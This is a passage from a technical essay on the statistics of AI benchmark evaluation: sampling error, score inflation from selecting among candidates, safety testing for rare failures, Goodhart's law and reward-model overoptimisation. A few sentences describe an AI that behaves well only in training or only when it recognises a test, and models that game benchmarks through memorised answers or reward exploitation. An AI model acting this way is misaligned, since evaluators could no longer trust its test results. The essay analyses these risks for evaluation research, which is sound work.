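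In the running example, the 500 coding tasks come from 12 projects. Across 129 systems with public results on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median ρ of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project. With an average of about 42 tasks per project, even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size to about 210 and raises the standard error from 1.8 points to about 2.8. The standard error is larger still because the projects are unequal in size, and only three of them have 40 tasks or more. Adding more tasks from the same 12 projects could never raise the effective sample size above about 350.

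That calculation is right if the evaluator cares about projects in general and these 12 are a sample of them. If the evaluator cares only about these 12, they are not a sample of projects and are better treated as *strata*, parts of the population that all appear in the sample of tasks in known proportions.

In a stratified sample, the developer draws nₕ tasks from each stratum h and weights the stratum's average by its share wₕ of the task distribution. The variance is

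Σ wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ,

where σₕ² is the task variance within stratum h. The differences between strata drop out, because no sample can contain too many tasks from an easy stratum. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. A plain random sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. With 50 tasks from each half, the variance is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, divided by 100, and the standard error falls to 3.9 points. A plain sample would need 160 tasks to do as well.

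Qiu's experiment with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how much the mix of problems can matter. He divided the problems into 35 groups by subject and level. When each sample contained all the problems from 12 groups, ordinary 95% intervals included the target 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix, they included it 99% of the time.

Stratifying also prevents a candidate that is strong on easy tasks from winning by luck because the sample contains too many of them. It doesn't protect against luck within a stratum. In a small stratum, every sampled task may have the same result, which makes the estimated σₕ² zero even though the true variance may not be. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a stratified evaluation of language models, uses conservative intervals that keep some width in this case.

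Correlation within groups is also hard to estimate from a sample with few groups. Qiu tried resampling whole groups, a method similar to the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. His 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, and never contained it when all the coding tasks came from one project. He recommends estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. In his tests on SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were almost as useful as results from ten for a typical new system.

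The third complication works in the developer's favour. If a developer draws n tasks without replacement from a pool of N, the sample leaves less of the pool unseen as n grows, and nothing remains uncertain about the pool's average (apart from run randomness) when n reaches N. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 − n/N),

where the second factor is the finite-population correction. *Bactrainus* (2025) applies it to a subset of 700 questions from a set of 7,405 and gets a 95% margin of at most 3.5 points. Its subset was simply the first part of the list, however, so the formula holds only if the order of the questions was as good as random. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for the performance and security of AI agents, reports a margin of 2.2 points for a manual check of 2,000 items, about a quarter of the benchmark. The correction would reduce that to 1.9.

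The correction applies only to the pool. Multiplying out the formula gives σ²/n − σ²/N, so the full variance has two parts:

σ²/n = (σ²/n − σ²/N) + σ²/N.

The bracketed term is the error in estimating the pool's average from the subset. The last term is the pool's own error as a sample of the wider task distribution. For a 79% model on 100 of the 500 coding tasks, the two standard errors are 3.6 and 1.8 points, which combine to give the original 4.1. Running all 500 tasks removes the first error but leaves the second.

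*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) concerns the first part. It simulates evaluations on 880 programming tasks and treats each model's average over all recorded attempts at those tasks as the correct answer. One of its designs tries every task once before repeating any, so no task is left out by chance. Intervals built this way can be narrow and correct for the 880 tasks but leave out the uncertainty about other programming tasks. They therefore don't account for the error a developer introduces by selecting on the full pool, which favours models that happen to do well on those particular tasks.

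### Covering every candidate at once

A standard error describes how far one sampled score typically is from true performance. A developer who compares K candidates may want a stronger assurance, that all K sampled scores are within ε of true performance except with some small probability δ. This assurance covers whichever candidate scores highest.

The number of tasks this takes follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave the general form of the earlier bound on inflation. For one candidate and n independent tasks with scores between 0 and 1, the lemma bounds the average of exp(t × error) by exp(t²/8n) for any t. When t is positive, an error of ε or more makes exp(t × error) at least exp(tε), so the probability of such an error is at most exp(t²/8n − tε). This bound is smallest at t = 4nε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

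Errors can go in either direction, which doubles the probability, and there are K candidates, which multiplies it by at most K. Setting 2K exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With 100 candidates, a tolerance of 2 points and δ = 5%, n is ln(4,000)/0.0008, or about 10,400 tasks. The table gives n for other cases at the same δ.

| Candidates | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
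|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 4,612 | 18,445 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 7,490 | 29,958 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 10,368 | 41,471 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 13,246 | 52,984 |

At a tolerance of 2 points, ten times as many candidates requires about 2,900 more tasks, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number of tasks needed. With 100 candidates and the 500 tasks of the running example, the formula guarantees a tolerance no tighter than 9.1 points.

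When the guarantee holds, it also limits regret, the gap in true performance between the best candidate and the winner. The winner's true performance is at most ε below its score, and the best candidate's true performance is at most ε above its own score. Since the winner scored at least as high as the best candidate, regret is at most 2ε, or 4 points in the example.

The bound is conservative, so most developers would need fewer than 10,400 tasks. Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest possible variance and the worst-case distribution of scores. If the scores are roughly normal, about 7,600 tasks are enough for candidates that pass half of them, and about 5,000 for candidates that pass 79%.

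Multiplying by K is also conservative, because it assumes the candidates' large errors never occur on the same sample, although those of similar candidates often do. If all 100 candidates had the same error, about 1,600 tasks would be enough at a 79% pass rate, as for a single candidate. The bound also covers the scores of weak candidates that had no chance of winning. On 10,400 tasks, the score of the best of 100 equally good, independent candidates with a 50% pass rate would be inflated by only about 1.2 points on average.

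But the bound is too optimistic if the tasks are related, because n must then be roughly the effective sample size. For an evaluator interested in other projects, twelve projects with a ρ of 0.034 can't provide the equivalent of 10,400 independent tasks, or even 400. The bound also requires the K candidates to be fixed before any of them is scored. A developer who writes the second prompt after seeing the first one's score has a much larger set of possible candidates than the two they tested.

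### What small subsets gain and risk

Running thousands of tasks per candidate is expensive, particularly for agents that may work on each one for hours, so researchers have looked for small subsets that give almost the same result as a full benchmark. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) treat this as a prediction problem in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They use earlier models' results to choose informative questions, then use regression to predict a new model's full score from its answers to those questions. Their methods beat earlier ones except when there was very little data to learn from.

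*EffiEval* (2025) selects about 5% of a benchmark and reports that the resulting rankings agree with the full ones at an average Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ equals 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way. With no ties, a τ of 0.9 means that two rankings disagree on 5% of pairs, which is nine or ten of the 190 pairs among 20 candidates. This is accurate enough for discarding the worse half, but a developer choosing the best candidate may pick the wrong one if the swapped pairs are near the top.

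Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, go further and give each model its own subset. Their method borrows item response theory from educational testing. It assigns each question j a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which describes how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A model with ability θ answers correctly with probability

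1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

The researchers estimated the difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 existing models. To test a new model, the procedure estimates its ability from the answers so far, then picks the question that is most informative at that ability. Such questions discriminate well, and the model has about an even chance of answering them correctly. The final result is the estimated ability, not the percentage correct.

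Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on saved checkpoints from six training runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints per run and six benchmarks. They used a checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures a similar skill. With 100 questions, the method's predictions were off by 8.7 places on average, against 16.9 for predictions from the percentage correct on random questions. Their measure of how much the results jumped from one checkpoint to the next fell from 19.8 to 6.1. The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per set against 0.75 in a set of 100 random MMLU questions.

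These results don't establish how accurate the method is for a candidate that a developer selects on the subset. The published figures are averages over all the checkpoints. To measure inflation, the researchers would have had to pick the checkpoint with the highest estimated ability and test it on fresh tasks, which they didn't do. Less noise should mean less inflation, but a smooth training curve is weak evidence of less inflation, because the curve also stays smooth if a set of questions overrates every checkpoint in a run by a similar amount. Wang makes the same point about ordinary training curves, which reuse the same questions at every step.

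Prediction errors averaged over all models can mislead when the model with the highest predicted score is selected. Suppose a subset predicts full-benchmark scores with unbiased, independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. If 20 candidates all have the same full-benchmark score, the highest prediction is still about 3.7 points above that score on average, by the earlier formula for the largest of 20 errors. The full benchmark is itself a sample of tasks, so its score can also differ from true performance.

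Using the fitted questions on newer models also relies on assumptions drawn from older ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the 102 models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't separate candidates that are better than those models. These are the candidates a frontier developer most wants to compare.

They also tried a single ability scale across all six benchmarks. The TruthfulQA score of one test model, Amber-6.7B, fell during training, but its estimated ability on that benchmark rose because the scale favoured questions that followed the general trend. The final version avoids this failure by using separate scales. A developer searching through many unusual candidates may still find one whose strengths and weaknesses don't follow the pattern of the older models, and could choose it because the score estimated from the subset is too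 high.

Choosing questions adaptively also complicates the error bars. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that picks questions adaptively and corrects for the unequal chances of picking each one. Modifying the method so that it never repeats a question breaks this correction. In tests on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the modified version's confidence intervals missed the true value far too often at moderate and large sample sizes, with almost no gain in accuracy.

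Testing on a small subset of tasks is a reasonable way to narrow a hundred candidates down to five. Those five should then be compared only on tasks that were not used in the first round.

### Rare failures and repeated attempts

Error bars of a few points are of little use when the question is whether a model ever does something dangerous. Suppose a model fails 1% of safety tasks, for instance by helping with a request it should refuse. It passes 100 independent tasks without a failure with probability

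0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A developer with ten such candidates is much more likely to get a perfect record. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail at least one task is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%, so at least one candidate gets a perfect record about 99% of the time. That candidate is as unsafe as the other nine. Correlation between the candidates' results helps the evaluator by making a misleading perfect record less likely. If all ten fail on exactly the same tasks, the chance of a perfect record stays at 37%.

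If a model passes all n tasks, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 tasks. This is called the "rule of three". It holds because a model with failure rate f passes all n tasks with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nf) when f is small and falls to 5% when nf = ln 20 ≈ 3.

With K candidates, the chance that any given set of unsafe ones produces a perfect record is at most K exp(−nf). Keeping it at 5% requires

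f = (ln K + 3) / n.

For ten candidates and 100 tasks, the limit on the failure rate is 5.3%. This limit holds whether or not the candidates are related, because it is calculated by adding up their chances of passing. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, a single candidate needs a perfect record on about 300 tasks, and the best of ten needs a perfect record on about 530.

A sample can reveal problems much rarer than the margin of error on its estimated rates would suggest. *MAPS* infers from its 2.2-point margin that its manual check would almost certainly have found any systematic translation error affecting more than about 2% of the benchmark, but the check was more sensitive than that. An error affecting 2% of items would appear about 40 times in a sample of 2,000, and by the rule of three, the reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that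 affected only 0.15% of items.

Reruns are especially misleading for rare failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) separates three rates that an evaluator might be estimating: the failure rate on one prompt, on a fixed bank of 32 prompts, and on the population the prompts come from. Suppose a model answers each of 32 prompts 100 times and never fails. Those 3,200 answers put its failure rate on the 32 prompts below about 0.1%. But they cover only 32 prompts drawn from the population, so the model could still fail every time on as many as 9% of all prompts.

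For a release decision, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many candidates the developer tested and how many distinct situations the test contains. *MAPS* has about 8,000 items, but only some concern security, and many are translations of the same task. If all 8,000 were independent safety tasks and a model passed every one, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.04%, or 400 failures in a million uses. If the translations were as closely related as those in MGSM, the 8,000 items would count as roughly 2,300 independent tasks, and the limit would be about 0.13% for a single candidate and 0.23% for the best of ten.

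An evaluator can also account for the number of attempts when setting the pass mark. Suppose a rule requires zero failures on 100 tasks and lets the developer try again with a new candidate each time. If the candidates are independent and each fails 1% of tasks, each has a 37% chance of passing, so the developer will need fewer than three attempts on average. Requiring new tasks for each attempt doesn't change that number. The rule has to limit the number of attempts or require more tasks as attempts accumulate.

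In tests for dangerous capabilities, success is the alarming result, so a cautious evaluator tries several prompts and sets of tools and counts the strongest version of the model. Selection then exaggerates the danger, which is the safer mistake. To get an accurate figure as well, the evaluator can improve the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. A developer who wants a reassuring result can instead submit the weakest of ten versions, and the calculation for ten unsafe candidates then applies unchanged. Even without such a choice, a model that succeeds on none of 100 dangerous tasks might still succeed on 3% of them in general, and someone who can keep trying new tasks may need only one success.

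## How far this is an instance of Goodhart's law

A developer who keeps the candidate with the best sampled score has turned the score into a target, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

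Strathern's wording is too strong for the examples so far. The best of 20 candidates has an inflated score, but picking it is usually still the developer's best choice. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more precisely, as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and a proxy (the measurable stand-in for the goal) to collapse. For a developer, the goal is true performance and the proxy is the sampled score. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and concede that these four don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that none of the four implies that every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

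### Regressional Goodhart and the value of a lead

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A sampled score fits this model almost exactly, with sampling error as the noise. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, lists the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart.

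The model tells us how much of a candidate's lead to believe. Suppose the candidates' true performances P are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the ability spread. Each sampled score is S = P + e, where the error e is normal with standard deviation s and unrelated to P. We want the fraction λ of a lead that is real. If λ is right, the part of P that it leaves unexplained has no relation to the score:

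Cov(P − λS, S) = τ² − λ(τ² + s²) = 0.

For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the unexplained part averages to the same value at every score. Solving for λ gives

expected true performance = μ + λ(S − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The fraction λ is the ability variance divided by the sum of the ability variance and the noise variance. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, λ is 9/(9 + 25) ≈ 0.26, and a candidate that scores 10 points above the group mean is on average about 2.6 points better than the mean in true performance. With 1,000 tasks, the noise variance falls from 25 to 2.5, and a candidate with the same lead is on average about 7.8 points better. The share of candidates that lead by 10 points or more also falls, from about 4% on 100 tasks to about 0.16% on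 1,000.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. If the candidates' results are independent and the values of μ, τ and s are right, the formula holds for the winner as for any other candidate. A longer search produces a bigger lead, and the formula discounts it by the same fraction. If the group mean is 50%, the best of 20 candidates scores 60.9% on average and has a true performance of 52.9%. The best of 1,000 scores 68.9% and has a true performance of 55.0%. The extra search adds 8 points to the score and about 2 to true performance.

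*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes!" But that requires knowing the ability spread, which is difficult. A developer could estimate its square by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance of the scores, which in this example gives 34 − 25 = 9. With 20 candidates, however, the standard error of the observed variance is about 11, so the estimate could easily be near zero or twice the true value.

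After strict selection, the score is also worse at ranking the remaining candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between a measure and a goal among the options with the highest measured values. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong when it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful. With normal noise they find only a very weak version, where the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. In the 100-task example, the correlation between score and true performance is 0.51 across all candidates, 0.18 among the top 1% by score and 0.14 among the top 0.01%.

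### Extremal Goodhart and the memorising model

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the learned relationship is a simplification that is accurate only for ordinary cases. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself is different at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

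A model that has memorised the answers to 100 sampled multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and guesses on everything else scores 100% on the sample, but its true performance is about 25%. If ordinary candidates average 50% with a spread of 3 points, the shrinkage formula predicts a true performance of 63% for this model. If the model had memorised a sample of 1,000 questions, the formula would predict 89%. The larger sample makes the prediction worse, because the model's true performance would still be about 25%.

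The earlier result that the sampled score is unbiased for a fixed candidate still holds. If the benchmark's builders had drawn 100 other questions, this model would have scored about 25% on average. Its score is perfect only because someone made the model after the draw and built the answers into it.

Selection alone could produce such a model if the set of candidates were large and varied enough. Suppose each candidate is a table of random answers to every question in the population, written before anyone draws the sample. Every table has a true performance of about 25%. On 100 questions, the best of 1,000 tables scores about 40% on average, and the best of a million scores about 47%. The best of 4¹⁰⁰ tables (a number with 61 digits) will usually get 99 or 100 questions right.

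The earlier bound on inflation shows why adding tasks may not help. For scores between 0 and 1, it is ½√(2 ln K / n) for K candidates and n tasks. If K = 4ⁿ, then ln K = n ln 4, so n cancels and the bound stays at 83 points. If K is fixed at 4¹⁰⁰, raising n from 100 to 10,000 lowers the bound from 83 points to about 8. The bound is therefore small only when n is large compared with ln K.

The shrinkage fraction also helps explain the failure. Almost all the tables have the same true performance, so the ability variance is close to zero and a lead in sampled score indicates almost no lead in true performance. If ten models with a true performance of 80% are added, the top scorer will almost certainly still be a table. A developer who considered only the ten models would get 80%, but one who also searches the tables gets 25%. The developer cannot infer the ability spread in this larger set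 from the spread measured among ordinary candidates.

Nobody can test 4¹⁰⁰ tables one at a time, but a developer who knows the answers can write the top-scoring table directly. The answers to 500 four-option questions take up only 1,000 bits, and a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry about 1,660 bits, though a given model might not be able to decode it. A network's weights can hold far more, and training on the tasks is a practical way to store the answers in them.

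A model with a perfect score on memorised tasks could have a true performance of 25% or 95%, and only testing it on other tasks can show which. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classes many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still perform well on new data. They regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law but don't claim that their theory predicts when it does harm, because it is unclear which distribution over possible models to use.

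### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a system breaks the link between proxy and goal. Selecting among finished models is not such an intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives almost the same example, in which choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs doesn't change how well the algorithm performs.

Changing a model to raise its score is an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without adding to what the students know. They call this metric manipulation, and building the test answers into a model has the same effect. They also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which contribute to good results on two different tests. Scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. Similarly, a developer might teach a model to follow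 a benchmark's answer format, which improves its performance on any task that uses the format but may not help at all on other tasks.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Score inflation can occur without one, since an honest developer choosing a model for its own use also gets an inflated score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the adversarial variant as the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, so ordinary score inflation is quite different from what Goodhart had in mind.

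An evaluator who approves models by their scores can create the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "non-causal cobra effect" when a regulator's incentive leads an agent to select on the regulator's metric and so makes a regressional effect worse. The earlier example, in which a developer submits the best of 20 candidates to an evaluator with a 60% pass mark, fits this definition. Developers can also specialise their models in what an evaluator tests.

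The model itself could be the adversary. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an AI system that does what people want only in the training cases, where it lacks the power to take over. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it, its test results don't represent its behaviour in use, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

### Errors that more tasks cannot remove

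Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the extremes. Sampling error causes such a divergence at any finite number of tasks, but the developer can reduce it by adding as many tasks as the budget allows. Adding tasks does not correct a wrong metric. If a coding benchmark's automated tests accept some repairs that no programmer would want to keep, a candidate that produces many of these repairs will be overrated as much on a million tasks as on 100.

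We can add such an error to the shrinkage formula. Let b be the standard deviation, across candidates, of the error that would remain if the developer ran every task in the population. If this error is also normal and unrelated to true performance,

λ = τ² / (τ² + b² + σ²/n),

where σ² is the task variance. More tasks reduce only σ²/n. The table shows what a 10-point lead is worth when the ability spread is 3 points and the success rate is near 50%.

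| Tasks | Sampling error only, in points | With a fixed metric error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The flaw in the metric accounts for little of the lost value compared with sampling error when there are 100 tasks, but for nearly all of it when there are 10,000. At that point, fixing the metric would help much more than adding tasks.

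A wrong metric can do far more damage if its errors are not small and normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly the content affects users' tastes. Across 100,000 settings, the measured and true values had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured value had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539. The designers were wrong about how users behave, so measuring more users who were assumed to behave the same way wouldn't have corrected the error.

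Discussions of benchmarks often mix the two kinds of error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to developers who train on public data that includes a benchmark's items, report results selectively or tune a model to its raters' preferences. Fresh tasks would expose the first two practices. But if the raters' preferences differ from what the evaluator wants, tuning to them would still raise scores on fresh tasks judged by the same raters.

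### Over-optimising a learned reward model

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in AI concern reward models. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and developers then optimise a language model for high predicted reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

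They optimised GPT-3-era language models against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

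best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. The proxy's own score continues to rise after gold reward has peaked. Larger proxies had smaller β and so a later, higher peak, and proxies trained on more comparisons also did better. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

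Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula as above and observe that regressional Goodhart alone could not produce the fall, because in that model the expected goal always rises with the proxy. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this no longer holds. Such an error recurs across responses because it comes from the reward model, whereas a sampling error comes from one draw of tasks and is replaced by an unrelated error in a new draw.

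Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the approximate gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much gain is achievable with M comparisons. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, KL), where KL is the limit on the divergence. The reason is similar to the argument for score inflation. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the gain can't exceed that of the best response included. For normally distributed rewards, the advantage of the best of 2M responses over the average grows only with the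 square root of the logarithm of M. If the gain were strictly proportional to √ln M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, would raise it by about 40%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, the predicted square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to choosing among normally distributed options using noisy feedback, which also describes choosing a model by its sampled score fairly well.

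### Heavy tails and bounded scores

Whether optimisation helps or harms can depend on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy equal to true utility plus an independent error, and selects only outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, then as the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outcomes falls back to the population average. This happens because an extremely high proxy value most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary utility. If the error has sufficiently light tails and utility has no upper limit, stricter selection raises average utility without limit.

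Kwa and colleagues also show that a limit on KL divergence doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, because a model can gain a huge average reward by giving a few extremely overrated responses slightly more often. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think it probably occurs because reward-model errors are not independent of utility.

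A sampled score and true performance both lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 and can't be heavy-tailed. For a candidate fixed before the tasks are drawn, large errors are also very unlikely, by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that its score on 100 independent tasks exceeds its true performance by 20 points or more is at most 0.03%, and with 500 tasks it is at most about 4 in 10¹⁸. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with some heavier-tailed errors, even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may not make it safe to select fewer than the top 14% of options. This warning doesn't apply to ordinary sampling error on a benchmark.

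Bounded scores alone don't guarantee that optimisation is harmless, since the memorising model's score is bounded too. For independent pass/fail tasks and candidates fixed before the draw, however, there is a guarantee that doesn't need normal distributions. A candidate with true performance p passes k of n tasks with a probability proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For two possible values p₂ > p₁, the ratio of these probabilities is

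(p₂/p₁)ᵏ × ((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which grows with k. Each additional pass makes the higher value more likely, whatever the spread of ability among the candidates. Expected true performance therefore never falls as the score rises. It can stay flat, as it does when every candidate is a random answer table.

The guarantee requires every candidate to face the same number of tasks. Kwa and colleagues show why unequal noise matters with an example in which true utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but its variance is 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Extreme proxy values then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average utility of the selected options tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because options near the top of the noisy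 range need a smaller error to reach an extreme proxy value. In either case, selection never finds the exceptional options. The earlier case of experimental candidates tested on far fewer tasks than an established one is a milder version of this problem.

Gao's rise and fall therefore doesn't apply to a developer who chooses among independent, finished candidates of similar origin, tested on equal numbers of tasks. Testing more candidates raises the winner's expected true performance by smaller and smaller amounts, but never starts to lower it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a misspecified reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A less capable agent can still do some good with the same flawed reward, so limits on optimisation can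 protect people from a wrong metric. When the only problem is sampling error among fixed candidates, limiting the search reduces the inflation of the winning score but doesn't lead to a better model.

The shrinkage formula and the need for an independent check carry over from reward models to sampled scores. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising one proxy and estimating the result with a second whose error is independent. Held-out tasks provide that second proxy. The guarantee against harm no longer holds once the developer uses the sampled tasks, or the scores on them, to create the next candidate, because later candidates are then not fixed before the tasks are drawn. True performance can then fall while the sampled score rises.

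## Search that learns from repeated scores

Developers usually test a prompt, look at its score, change something and test again on the same tasks. In this *adaptive search*, later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones, so the bounds for K fixed candidates no longer apply.

Those bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of a candidate that existed before the tasks were drawn. A prompt written in response to an earlier score doesn't meet this condition. That score depended on which tasks were in the sample, so the prompt is not independent of them.

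A little dependence does little damage. Suppose the developer decides in advance to test prompt B next if prompt A passes at least 390 of the 500 coding tasks, and prompt C otherwise. Only three prompts can ever come up, and all of them existed before the draw, so the bound holds with K = 3. The difficulty is that the number of possibilities grows quickly. A developer who would respond differently to each of the 501 possible scores has 501 possible second prompts and 501² possible third prompts. After k scores, the next candidate is one of 501ᵏ, so ln K is about 6.2k and the bound on its inflation becomes

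½√(2 × 6.2k / 500).

The bound is 8 points after one score, 25 after ten and 79 after 100, when it is practically useless. For 101 candidates fixed in advance, it is 6.8 points. When the search learns from repeated scores, the bound grows with the square root of k rather than the square root of log k.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same argument in terms of description length. If everything the developer has learned from the tasks fits in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible next candidates. Shorter feedback therefore gives a tighter bound on the gap between the sampled score and true performance.

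### A vote among random answer sets

An upper bound can be much larger than anything that happens, but Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack whose inflation really does grow with √k. It uses n yes-or-no questions to which the developer knows none of the answers. The developer submits k sets of answers made by flipping coins, each with a true performance of 50%, and sees the scores. Some are a little above half and some a little below. The developer reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, so that a score of 47% becomes 53%, and then submits one final set that gives each question the answer most of the sets give. (Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sets. Reversing them uses all the feedback and makes the calculation simpler.)

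To find the vote's score, we mark each set +1 for every question it gets right and −1 for every question it gets wrong. If mᵢ is the average mark of set i, the set's score is (1 + mᵢ)/2. Over random sets, mᵢ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Reversing the low scorers replaces mᵢ with its absolute value. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the average mark after the reversals is about 0.8/√n.

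On any one question, the k marks add up to 0.8k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The vote is right when the sum is positive. Since the mean is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations above zero,

sampled score of the vote ≈ Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With k = 100 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. The best single random set scores about 54%. On new questions, all the sets are still coin flips, and so is the vote, which gets half of them right.

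| Random sets tested on 1,000 questions | Score of the best single set | Score of the vote | True performance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 94% | 50% |

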